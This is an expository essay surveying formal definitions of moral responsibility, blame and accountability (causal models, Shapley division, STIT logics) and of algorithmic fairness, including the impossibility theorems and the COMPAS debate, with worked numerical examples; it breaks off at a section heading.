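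Of the formal proposals here, only this one tries to capture a grasp of moral distinctions. The definition requires a machine to distinguish what we permit from what we forbid, but not to permit the same things, so a machine that permitted exactly what we forbid would qualify. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues accept this peculiar result in general terms, since they count badly behaved machines as explicit ethical agents, much as we count wicked people as moral agents.

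The definition also depends on what the manufacturer promises about its robot. If it guarantees that the robot will never do anything wrong, every wrong action counts as a malfunction, and the robot is no longer explicitly ethical even though its code has not changed.

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think existing law can already handle implicit agents. If a robot floor cleaner that cannot reason about toddlers pushes one down the stairs, the blame goes to its makers or to whoever left it unsupervised, under the ordinary rules for products. If the cleaner can weigh such things and usually does, its makers can no longer guarantee the outcome, only that it will take certain considerations into account. A court would then have to ask whether the cleaner had a good excuse, which is closer to how we judge a careless person than to how we judge a product.

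## Formal definitions of responsibility and blame

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most analyses of moral responsibility share. The person must have had some causal influence on the outcome, been able to consider the possible consequences of their actions, and been free to act differently.

Computers make all three conditions harder to check. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The software had errors, the interface was bad, the testing was inadequate, and the people who received the accident reports did too little about them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, because each failing alone might not have killed anyone. Philosophers call this the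 problem of many hands. A formal definition ought to be most useful in such cases, since it is meant to replace an argument about who was responsible with a calculation.

### Causes in a structural-equation model

The calculation usually begins with a structural-equation model, a causal model like the one in Kenton and colleagues' test for agency. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and equations determine the rest. To find out what would have happened otherwise, we set one variable to a new value, keep the other equations unchanged and solve them again.

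Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, explain causation with a standard small case. Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. Billy is standing by with his own rock, and would have thrown it if she hadn't. The model has three variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: *ST* (Suzy throws), *BT* (Billy throws) and *BS* (the bottle shatters). The equations are

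*BT* = 1 − *ST*

*BS* = 1 if *ST* = 1 or *BT* = 1, and otherwise 0.

An actual cause is an event that brought about the outcome in a particular case. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl modified the usual test for a cause, which asks whether the outcome would have failed to happen without the event, by letting us hold some other variables at their actual values. Suzy's throw is an actual cause under their test because Billy did not throw, so we can hold *BT* at 0 while setting *ST* to 0, and the bottle survives. If we did not hold *BT* fixed, setting *ST* to 0 would make *BT* 1 and the bottle would shatter anyway, so we would wrongly conclude that Suzy's throw did not cause it to shatter.

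The full definition has three conditions. The cause and the outcome must both have happened. There must be some set of variables such that, if we hold them at their actual values, changing the cause prevents the outcome. No smaller part of the cause may pass the same test, which rules out "Suzy threw and sneezed" as a cause.

### How close an act was to being decisive

Being a cause is all or nothing, but people speak of being more or less responsible. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned causation into a number by counting how much else would have had to change. They used an earlier version of the Halpern–Pearl test, which lets us move the other variables away from their actual values, with a safeguard against changes that would spoil the outcome by themselves. If *k* is the least number of such changes needed to make the act decisive, then the act's degree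 of responsibility is

1/(*k* + 1),

and it is 0 if the act was not a cause at all.

Suppose eleven people vote and the winner needs a majority. If the vote is 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has degree 1. If the vote is 11–0, five others must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so *k* is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. In a larger vote that ends 1001–0, the degree falls to 1/501. People who voted for the loser have degree 0.

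These numbers are not shares of a whole, since they add up to 6 in a 6–5 vote and to 11/6 in an 11–0 vote. The only voter in a 1–0 election and each of the hundred majority voters in a 100–99 election also have the same degree, 1, though any of the hundred can fairly object that ninety-nine others voted the same way. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

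The degree of responsibility should not be read as a measure of guilt, because it falls for everyone when an outcome has more causes than it needs. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a bottle together, each person has degree 1/2 if either rock alone would have broken it, but degree 1 if breaking it took both. In some cases under American tort law, which governs compensation for harm, a defendant's responsibility does not shrink when another wrongdoer also caused the injury. If the bottle was worth $100 and Billy has no money, its owner may be able to recover the full amount from Suzy.

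The degree of responsibility also depends on which variables the model includes. If both children throw and Suzy's rock arrives first, a model with only *ST*, *BT* and *BS* makes both throws causes, each with degree 1/2. If we add variables for whose rock hits, and Billy's rock hits only when Suzy's doesn't, Billy's throw is no longer a cause and his degree drops to 0. Suzy's rises to 1, because we can hold "Billy's rock misses" fixed while removing her throw. But Billy has perfect aim, so a modeller may rule out the case where he throws alone and misses as unreasonable, and then Suzy's degree returns to 1/2.

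"Billy's throw was a cause" was therefore true in the simple model and false in the detailed one, which cannot happen if the simple model is a sound abstraction of the detailed one. The extra variables are clearly an improvement here, since anyone watching could see which rock hit. For the Therac-25, nobody has a comparable way to decide whether "management overconfidence" should be one variable or five. Chockler and Halpern add that a court would probably still hold Billy partly responsible, so even the better model does not settle the legal question.

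### Blame and what the agent believed

We need all the relevant facts to work out an agent's degree of responsibility, but the agent often did not know them when acting. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting. To calculate it, we work out the degree of responsibility in each situation the agent thought possible, then take the average, weighting each situation by the probability the agent gave it.

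They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten marksmen. One has live bullets, but nobody knows which. After they fire, the one with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have 0. If each thought he had a one in ten chance of having live bullets, all ten have degree of blame 1/10. The two measures can also be at opposite extremes. A child who pulls a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father has degree of responsibility 1, but may have degree of blame 0.

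Taken literally, this definition lets people escape blame through ignorance. A doctor who never read the warnings about a drug, and so believed it harmless, gets no blame when it kills a patient with high blood pressure. Chockler and Halpern reply that we can instead use the beliefs the doctor ought to have had, which makes the blame high. This is a sensible repair, but it depends on a standard of care that the formula does not provide.

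Blame also depends on whether it is judged from beliefs held before or after the act. In one of their examples, a farmer sprays insecticide, which raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent, and a cold costs the neighbour $300. Before anyone falls ill, the expected damage from spraying is $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one in three chance that the spraying caused it, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3 and the damage attributable to him is $100. Different legal theories have favoured the beliefs the agent had before acting, those the agent should have had, and those that are reasonable afterwards.

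### What the alternative would have cost

Neither measure considers what else the agent could have done, or at what price. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner put both into their definition of blameworthiness. For each alternative, we take the reduction in the probability of the harm that it offered, δ, and scale it down if the alternative was costlier than the act:

blameworthiness = δ × (*N* − extra cost)/*N*

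The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure that any alternative gives. The cost may include effort, time, distress or danger. The modeller chooses the number *N*, which must exceed the cost of every available action.

Suppose a nurse sets a drug pump without ringing the pharmacy to confirm the dose, and the patient gets an overdose. Given what she knew, ringing would have cut the probability of an overdose from 0.5 to 0.1, a reduction of 0.4, but added 2 units of delay and trouble. Her blameworthiness is therefore 0.4 × (*N* − 2)/*N*, which is 0.32 if *N* is 10 and 0.2 if *N* is 4. It approaches 0.4 as *N* grows and zero as *N* shrinks towards 2.

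These results differ only in *N*, which reflects how much trouble we think a nurse should accept to make a patient safer. People who argue over whether she was to blame disagree about exactly this. A hospital that disciplines staff whose blameworthiness exceeds 0.25 would discipline her at *N* = 10 and clear her at *N* = 4. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the discount for cost is "somewhat subjective" and expect *N* to vary with the situation.

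Because of the constraint on *N*, adding an absurd option that the nurse rightly ignored can make her more to blame for not telephoning. Suppose she could also have driven across the city to fetch the pharmacist, at a cost of 100. *N* must now exceed 100, so the discount for a phone call costing 2 is less than 2 per cent, and her blameworthiness is at least 0.392. A modeller can avoid this by leaving the drive out of the model, but then choosing which options to include also requires a moral judgement.

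The degree of blame also depends on which variables count as costs, which is partly up to the modeller. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the trolley problem, in which someone diverts a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. They count the person who pulls the lever as fully blameworthy for the one death. This follows if the cost of leaving the lever alone excludes the five deaths. If it included them, the degree of blame would be much lower.

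The formula can reasonably be defended because it makes people express their disagreement as one visible number, *N*, which they can argue about. Once they agree on *N*, they can treat similar cases alike. But somebody has to fix *N* before the accident, as with the level of abstraction for judging agency.

*The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (2019) defines the degree of blameworthiness as the cost of the sacrifice, so it does not need *N*. The degree is therefore in the same units as the cost, and someone still has to decide how large a sacrifice is too large to demand.

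### Intention

People judge deliberate harm more severely than accidental harm, but blameworthiness as defined above ignores the difference. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the agent would not have acted if that outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

In the ordinary trolley case, fix the death of the person on the side track and ask whether the agent would still pull the lever. The agent would, because the five still need saving, so the agent did not intend the death. In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person there. The verdict now depends on how we write the model:

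- If one variable stands for the death, and the death stops the trolley, then fixing the death saves the five without the lever. The agent intended the death.
- If separate variables stand for the collision and the death, only the collision stops the trolley. Fixing the death alone saves nobody, so the agent intended to hit the person but not to kill them.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest using the single variable when the agent can't imagine hitting the person without killing them. This is principled because it ties the choice of variables to how the agent thinks. But it also gives a defendant a strong reason to claim that they could imagine one without the other.

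The definition also needs a reference set of alternatives to compare the act with. In one example, a man can save two drowning people and ruin his new shoes, save one person and keep the shoes dry, or do nothing. He saves one. If the only alternative in the set is doing nothing, he counts as intending to save that person. If the set also includes saving two, he counts as intending to protect his shoes as well, which seems right. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include that option because society regards it as the moral choice. The definition of intention therefore already depends on some of the moral judgement that intention was meant to inform.

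*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) defines numerical measures of agency and intention for machines that act under uncertainty. The measures are meant for use after an accident. The analysis also generates counterfactual versions of what happened as further evidence of whether the machine was acting to bring about the harm.

### When no single person makes a difference

Any definition based on the difference an agent made has trouble with outcomes that would have happened anyway. In the best-known case, devised by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, a third man, Black, would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. Jones intended the death, and his act is an actual cause of it because we can hold Black's inaction fixed. His blameworthiness, however, depends on what he believed about Black, and it is exactly 0 if he was certain that Black would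 intervene and succeed.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, and compare Jones to someone who votes for a candidate whom the army would have installed anyway. The comparison works for voting but less well for poisoning, where most people would want to convict Jones whatever he believed about Black. Jones still meets the definitions of causation and intention, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give no formula for combining the three ingredients into a verdict of moral responsibility.

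The same problem arises even when no one intends harm. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does too, and the fish die out. Since no one believed that his own restraint would help, each has blameworthiness close to 0, although together they caused the loss.

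Friedenberg and Halpern's solution is to start with the group. They compare the probability of the harm as things stood with its probability under a coordinated alternative, such as a system of fines, and apply the same discount for cost. If the fishermen share no language and could not have coordinated, the cost is enormous and the group's blameworthiness is near 0. If coordination would have cut the probability of collapse from 1 to 0.1 at a cost of a tenth of *N*, the group's blameworthiness is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

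They then divide this among the members with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. Each member's share is the average amount by which joining raises the group's blameworthiness, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time. Suppose the fishermen can save the fish only by holding back. Then 91 of them must do so. A group of 90 can achieve nothing, so the 91st to join raises the group's blameworthiness from zero to its full value. Each fisherman is 91st in a hundredth of the orders, so each gets a hundredth of the blameworthiness, or 0.0081.

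The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies three axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the individual figures add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- **Symmetry:** renaming the members changes nothing.
- **Strong monotonicity:** if a member adds at least as much to every group in one scenario as in another, that member's figure is at least as high.

The theorem is sound, but anyone who rejects one of its axioms need not accept its conclusion. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective blame to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and can't be divided among them by percentage. He would presumably reject the efficiency axiom. A court that lets the injured party collect all the damages from one defendant in effect rejects it too, although Friedenberg and Halpern think such rules reflect considerations besides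 blame.

A worked example shows how strongly blame depends on each member's beliefs and costs. A bill needs four votes from a committee of seven and fails because five members vote no. Member 1, who votes no, believes that each of the others has a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, that *n* members lobbying together could raise everyone's chance by 5*n* percentage points at a cost of 100*n*, and that changing her own vote would cost her a further 2,000. Each of the other members differs from her in one respect.

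| Member | Difference from member 1 | Group's blameworthiness | Her own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | changing her own vote would cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | thought lobbying less effective (3*n* points) | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 5 | thought the others had only a 40 per cent chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Member 6 bears a little blame despite voting for the bill, because she could have lobbied. Members 1 and 2 cast the same vote with the same effect, but member 2 is more to blame because voting yes would have had a lower cost for her. That is fair if member 1's cost is real hardship, but if it is only stubbornness, being stubborn has reduced her blame. Friedenberg and Halpern allow society to substitute its own view of the costs, as it can for beliefs.

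### Seeing to it that

Logicians instead approach responsibility by asking what an agent's choice guarantees. *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications* (2021) illustrates the basic operator with the formula [*i*]*door_closed*, which means that agent *i*, by making one of its available choices, sees to it that the door is closed. Logics with this operator are called STIT logics, from "seeing to it that".

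In the usual versions of the logic, the guarantee must hold whatever everyone else does. No single voter in the election therefore sees to it that the candidate wins, whether the vote is 11–0 or 6–5, because the other ten could have voted differently. Any six of the winning voters do see to it together. Chockler and Halpern's definition gives each winning voter a degree of responsibility of 1/6 at 11–0 and 1 at 6–5, whereas this logic attributes the victory only to groups.

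Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner object that STIT logic cannot express counterfactuals, so it will have difficulty with cases like Suzy and Billy. But STIT logic can express duties, and their own formula has no variable for them. Suppose that a lifeguard and a passing tourist, equally good swimmers, both watch somebody drown. Their formula makes the two equally blameworthy, because the chance of rescue and the cost were the same for both. Most people would blame the lifeguard more, because rescuing swimmers was the lifeguard's duty. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge a related gap, which is that the law considers how far someone departed from a legal norm but their definition does not.

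The logic in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) includes obligation alongside agency, knowledge and intention, with a separate operator for each. It combines these operators into formulas for three categories of responsibility that the logician Jan Broersen distinguished: causal, informational and motivational. Roughly, these concern what an agent brought about, what the agent brought about knowingly, and what the agent meant to bring about. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) adds time, so it can represent duties that persist and the legal power to change what people owe each other. It follows the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, for whom one person's duty corresponds to another person's claim.

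Knowledge also matters when someone could have prevented a harm but did not know how. A technician who could have stopped a gas leak by closing one of two valves, but did not know which, was able to prevent it only in the sense that one of the available actions would have worked. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, treat blameworthiness as having been able to prevent the harm, and give a complete set of logical rules for how it interacts with knowledge in games where players lack some information. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) compares this counterfactual responsibility with responsibility for seeing to it that the harm happens, in settings where people decide in turn. The order matters because an early choice may leave the harm avoidable, while a later one makes it certain.

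These logics give yes-or-no answers, whereas Halpern's definitions give degrees. The logics are therefore less useful for dividing damages, but they don't require choosing an *N*.

### Two cars on snow

Real systems act repeatedly, and their actions sometimes fail. Researchers often describe them with Markov models, in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the actions taken in it. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) studies how to divide blame among agents that make a series of decisions together. Mu and Najib's *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (May 2026) gives a method for attributing responsibility to agents that act at the same time and may choose their actions at random.

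Their example has two self-driving cars approaching a junction in snow. If car 1 brakes, it has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop. Car 2 has a 0.6 chance of failing. Neither car brakes, and they crash. To divide the responsibility, Mu and Najib calculate the probability of a crash when some cars keep to what they did and the rest do their best to prevent it:

- Both keep to not braking: 1.
- Only car 1 does, and car 2 brakes: 0.6.
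- Only car 2 does, and car 1 brakes: 0.2.
- Both brake: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

The Shapley value averages each car's contribution over the two orders of joining. Car 1 gets ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and car 2 gets ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The total is 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked, and it is assigned to neither car. If both had braked and crashed anyway, each would have had responsibility 0.

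The method handles chance well, and leaving the unavoidable part unassigned is better than forcing the shares to add up to 1. But car 1 bears more responsibility only because its brakes would have worked better. If car 2 had no brakes, its chance of failing to stop would be 1, and the same calculation would give car 1 a responsibility of 0.8 and car 2 a responsibility of 0. Under this method, a company that sent a car without brakes onto an icy road would bear no responsibility for the crash.

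Mu and Najib could answer that the model should include the company's earlier decision to send the car out, which would give the company its share of responsibility. This is surely the right repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar idea in work by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who trace a drunk driver's crash back to the decision to drink. But responsibility then depends on how far back the modeller starts, which the calculation doesn't determine.

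Mu and Najib also let agents consider responsibility when they choose. Each agent weighs its expected reward against the responsibility it would bear, and Mu and Najib show how to compute combinations of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing its strategy alone. A gap in the measure would affect these agents' choices, because they have a reason to lower their measured responsibility whether or not doing so reduces the harm. Mu and Najib say they are not formalising moral responsibility, which they regard as extremely complex and unsettled, but they hope to contribute to work on it.

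### Answering to somebody

All the numbers so far measure an agent's relation to an outcome. Accountability in its usual sense is a relation between people, in which one party has to explain itself to another. (Floridi and Sanders used the word in a weaker sense, to mean being the source of a morally significant outcome.) Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, surveyed how several disciplines use the term. They cite a review that found 113 different conceptions of accountability in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone, but they also find a core that much of the literature agrees on.

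On this account, accountability means that an agent is answerable to those with a legitimate claim in its work. The process has three phases. First, the agent reports on its conduct. Then the other party questions the report, and the agent explains or defends what it did. Finally, the other party reaches a judgement, which may lead to a sanction or to a remedy, such as compensation or a change in procedure to prevent a recurrence. This process requires that the other party have the right to demand justification and to impose sanctions if the justification fails.

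A structural-equation model contains none of these rights. Two accidents could have identical variables, equations and values even though the operator answers to a hospital board in one and to nobody in the other. The child with the gun was the decisive cause of a death but has little to answer for, while a minister may have to answer to parliament for a blunder by officials he never met. In principle, we can add the missing relation to a formal description by listing who owes an account to whom, about what, and with what sanctions. The logics of directed duties are suited to this. But the entries in that list come from laws, contracts and customs, and cannot be derived from causal analysis.

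Cranefield and Oren want software agents that can give accounts, demand them and learn from them. They contrast this aim with earlier work on multi-agent systems, which concentrated on assigning blame for failures. To give accounts, an agent has to decide beforehand what to record and recognise who is entitled to ask. A blame calculation may help in the judgement phase, but it can't replace the questioning that comes before.

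The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues for keeping liability and accountability separate. Liability is about finding someone to compensate for the harm, and once that person is found, the others can stop worrying. In her view, accountability applies to everyone connected with the outcome, and holding one person accountable does not make anyone else less accountable. Shapley values, by contrast, divide a fixed total among the parties, so each party gains by enlarging someone else's share.

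The people nearest to an accident, such as pilots and maintenance workers, tend to take the blame for systems over which they had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls them moral crumple zones, after the parts of a car that absorb the force of a crash. One of the Therac-25's operators ignored an error message before an overdose. A model with one variable for the warning and one for her response would assign her high blameworthiness, because she could have stopped the treatment with almost no effort. Such a model leaves out her testimony that the machine produced cryptic error messages so often, and most of them had so little to do with patient safety, that she had become used to ignoring them.

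## Formal definitions of fairness, and the theorems that limit them

Whereas a definition of responsibility traces one outcome back to the people behind it, a definition of fairness compares how a procedure treats different people, such as two applicants for the same loan, or all the men and all the women who applied. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen such definitions for programs that score or select people, and have proved that several of the most popular ones cannot all hold at once except in special cases.

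### Three spaces and two assumptions

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) attributes much of the disagreement to confusion between three "spaces", which it illustrates with college admissions. The construct space contains the applicants as they really are in the respects that matter, such as ability or perseverance, and the distance between any two applicants reflects how much they really differ. The observed space contains what the college can record, such as grades, test marks and answers to a questionnaire about perseverance. The decision space contains the outcomes, such as "admit" and "reject".

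A program turns observations into decisions, but the fairness people care about relates decisions to the construct space. Friedler and colleagues call a mapping *f* fair if applicants who are really close get close outcomes:

*d*(*x*, *y*) ≤ ε implies *d*′(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) ≤ ε′

Here *d* is the distance between two people in the construct space, *d*′ is the distance between their outcomes, and ε and ε′ are small tolerances. Nobody can measure *d*, so nobody can check the condition without assuming something about how the observations relate to the constructs. Friedler and colleagues name two assumptions:

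- **What you see is what you get:** distances between people in the records match the real distances, apart from a small error.
- **We're all equal:** the groups have almost the same distribution in the construct space, or we ought to treat them as if they had.

A college is fair, on the assumption that "what you see is what you get", if it treats applicants with similar records similarly. On the assumption that "we're all equal", it avoids discrimination by giving the groups similar outcomes. Each policy does harm if the other assumption is correct. Suppose one group's test marks are ten points lower on average. If the marks are accurate, equalising admission rates means turning away better-prepared applicants for worse-prepared ones. If the gap comes from poor questions, admitting by marks penalises that group for flaws in the test.

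The marks are identical in both cases, so we cannot tell which case we are in by analysing them. Other evidence may help. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, an American admissions test, worked differently for African-American students. But such research compares the test with other observations, not with ability itself.

### Treating similar people similarly

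Even with perfect measurements, a yes-or-no decision cannot meet Friedler and colleagues' condition, because somewhere two nearly identical applicants fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had avoided this difficulty in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) by letting the program give each person a probability of each outcome. Their definition of individual fairness is

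*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

where *M*(*x*) is the set of probabilities for person *x*, *D* is the statistical distance between two such sets, and *d* runs from 0 to 1. If two applicants are at distance 0.1, their chances of admission may differ by at most ten percentage points. Applicants near the cut-off therefore enter something like a lottery.

The definition takes *d* as given, and nearly all the moral judgement goes into choosing it. Somebody has to decide how far apart to place an applicant with good grades and one with slightly worse grades and a full-time job. The formula also sets only an upper limit on differences in treatment, so a college that rejects everyone satisfies it.

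### Comparing groups

Group fairness avoids the need for a distance by comparing statistics. Let *A* be a person's group, *Y* the actual outcome (1 if a defendant reoffends, say), *Ŷ* the program's yes-or-no prediction and *S* its score between 0 and 1. For any two groups *a* and *b*, the main criteria are:

- **Equal selection rates** (also called demographic or statistical parity): P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *b*).
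- **Equal error rates** (equalized odds): P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *b*), for both *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.
- **Predictive parity:** P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *A* = *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *A* = *b*).
- **Calibration within groups:** P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = *a*) = *s*, for every score *s* and every group.

Equal error rates and predictive parity look similar, but *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out that error rates concern decisions given outcomes, while predictive parity concerns outcomes given decisions. For example, a defendant who would never have reoffended wants to know how likely the program was to flag him anyway, while a judge reading the flag wants to know how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend.

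*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) argues for equal error rates and against equal selection rates. A bank could equalise its selection rates by lending to qualified people in one group and unqualified people in another. If the groups repay at different rates, requiring equal selection rates also rules out a program that predicts every repayment correctly. Both objections are good if we trust the records of who was qualified and who repaid, but someone who assumes that we're all equal may distrust those records.

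Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which applies only to people with the favourable outcome. In lending, borrowers who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but the criterion does not constrain how the bank treats those who would default.

### Changing a person's group in a model

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses structural-equation models like those that define actual causes. The prediction for a person has to stay the same when we change that person's group in the model and recompute everything that depends on it:

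P(*Ŷ*<sub>*A*←*a*</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*<sub>*A*←*b*</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

*X* stands for the recorded facts about the person and *U* for unrecorded background factors. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that applying the definition requires a causal graph that specifies every path by which group membership can influence the outcome.

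The result of the test depends heavily on that graph. Suppose the modeller explains the ten-point gap in test marks by writing *mark* = *ability* − 10 for one group, because its schools have less money, and *mark* = *ability* for the other. An applicant from the poorer schools who gets 62 must have ability 72, so she would have got 72 in the other group. A college that admits at 70 rejects her but would have admitted her if she had belonged to the other group, so it fails the test. If the modeller instead writes *mark* = *ability* for everybody, changing her group doesn't change her mark, and the college passes with the same applicants and rule. Both models fit the marks, and they express Friedler and colleagues' two assumptions as equations.

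Hardt and colleagues call a test "oblivious" if it uses only the joint statistics of group, outcome and prediction, as all the group criteria above do. They proved that two causal structures that seem to differ in fairness can produce identical joint statistics, so that no oblivious test can tell them apart. A causal model can distinguish them, but only through assumptions that the modeller supplies. Some critics also deny that one can change a person's race or sex in a model while leaving the rest of the person unchanged.

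### Why the group criteria conflict

Critics and defenders of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, disagreed over whether a fair score should satisfy predictive parity or equal error rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a single equation, derived by counting alone, to show that the two criteria conflict.

Take *n* defendants, of whom a fraction *p*, the base rate, go on to reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the fraction of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag, so it correctly flags *pn*(1 − FNR) people. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the fraction of flagged people who do reoffend, so for each person it flags correctly there are (1 − PPV)/PPV whom it flags wrongly. The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by the (1 − *p*)*n* people who do not reoffend:

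FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 0.5 and 0.3.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| False positive rate | 0.47 | 0.20 |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who would never reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

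The designer can change which rates are unequal but cannot make them all equal. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 0.20 while keeping its PPV at 0.6 raises its false negative rate to 0.7. If both groups instead have a false positive rate of 0.20 and a false negative rate of 0.3, a flag is right 78 per cent of the time in group A and 60 per cent in group B. Equal opportunity is easier to combine with predictive parity, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes, but doing so leaves a gap in false positive rates. The table is an example, if the flagged outcome is the one whose detection we want to equalise.

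The equation also implies that the conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. It also disappears if PPV is 1, because the right-hand side is then 0 whatever the base rate. For example, a program that never flags anyone wrongly and misses 30 per cent of reoffenders in each group satisfies both criteria. Summaries of the theorem tend to omit this case, perhaps because predicting crime without false positives is considered unrealistic.

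Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They combine calibration with two balance conditions: people who reoffend must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who don't. Call these averages *x* and *y*. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so

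*p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which rearranges to *p*(1 − *x* + *y*) = *y*.

If this holds for two different base rates, both *y* and 1 − *x* + *y* must be 0. Then *x* is 1, and the score is 1 for everyone who reoffends and 0 for everyone who doesn't. All three conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. These limits also apply to a judge who estimates risks by intuition.

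Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates when base rates differ. With error rates of 0.2 and 0.3 in both groups, the program flags 45 per cent of group A and 35 per cent of group B. These percentages would match only if the program flagged reoffenders and non-reoffenders at the same rate, which would make the flag useless for predicting reoffending. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration, each taken over the whole range of scores. They also point out that researchers studying educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already found that their definitions of fairness were incompatible.

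### What it costs to equalise the errors

Hardt and colleagues show how to equalise error rates by adjusting a finished program's output, without retraining it. Suppose we have only the flags in the table and want to match group B's error rates to group A's. One permitted adjustment is to keep the original decision for a random 47 per cent of group B, flag another 37 per cent regardless, and clear the remaining 16 per cent. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 0.47 and a false negative rate of 0.3. The adjustment wrongly flags about 187 more people in group B and makes nobody in group A better off.

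A designer who has full scores instead of flags has better options, such as setting different thresholds for different groups. Hardt and colleagues also see a benefit in the loss of accuracy, because it gives the decision-maker a reason to collect better data about the group whose outcomes it predicts badly. That seems plausible for a bank, which loses money on its mistakes, but less so for a court, because most of the harm falls on the people it wrongly detains.

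### Base rates are observations too

The theorems take *Y* as given, but *Y* is also in the observed space. Kleinberg and colleagues, for instance, define recidivism as future arrest, but people can reoffend without being arrested.

Suppose that police arrest every reoffender in group A but only 60 per cent of those in group B, whether or not the program flagged them. The recorded base rates are still 0.5 for group A and 0.3 for group B, but the true rate is 0.5 in both. The program flagged 350 people in group B, and police arrested 210 of them. Those 210 are 60 per cent of the flagged people who reoffended, so all 350 reoffended. The flag seemed equally reliable in both groups because the arrest records showed that 60 per cent of flagged people reoffended in each, but the true figure for group B is 100 per cent.

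The records are unchanged, but when we replace "what you see is what you get" with an assumption about policing, a program that satisfied predictive parity now violates it badly. With equal real base rates, the theorem no longer rules out a program that meets both criteria, but a designer who has only the arrest records cannot tell whether a given program meets them.

### Attempts to soften the conflict

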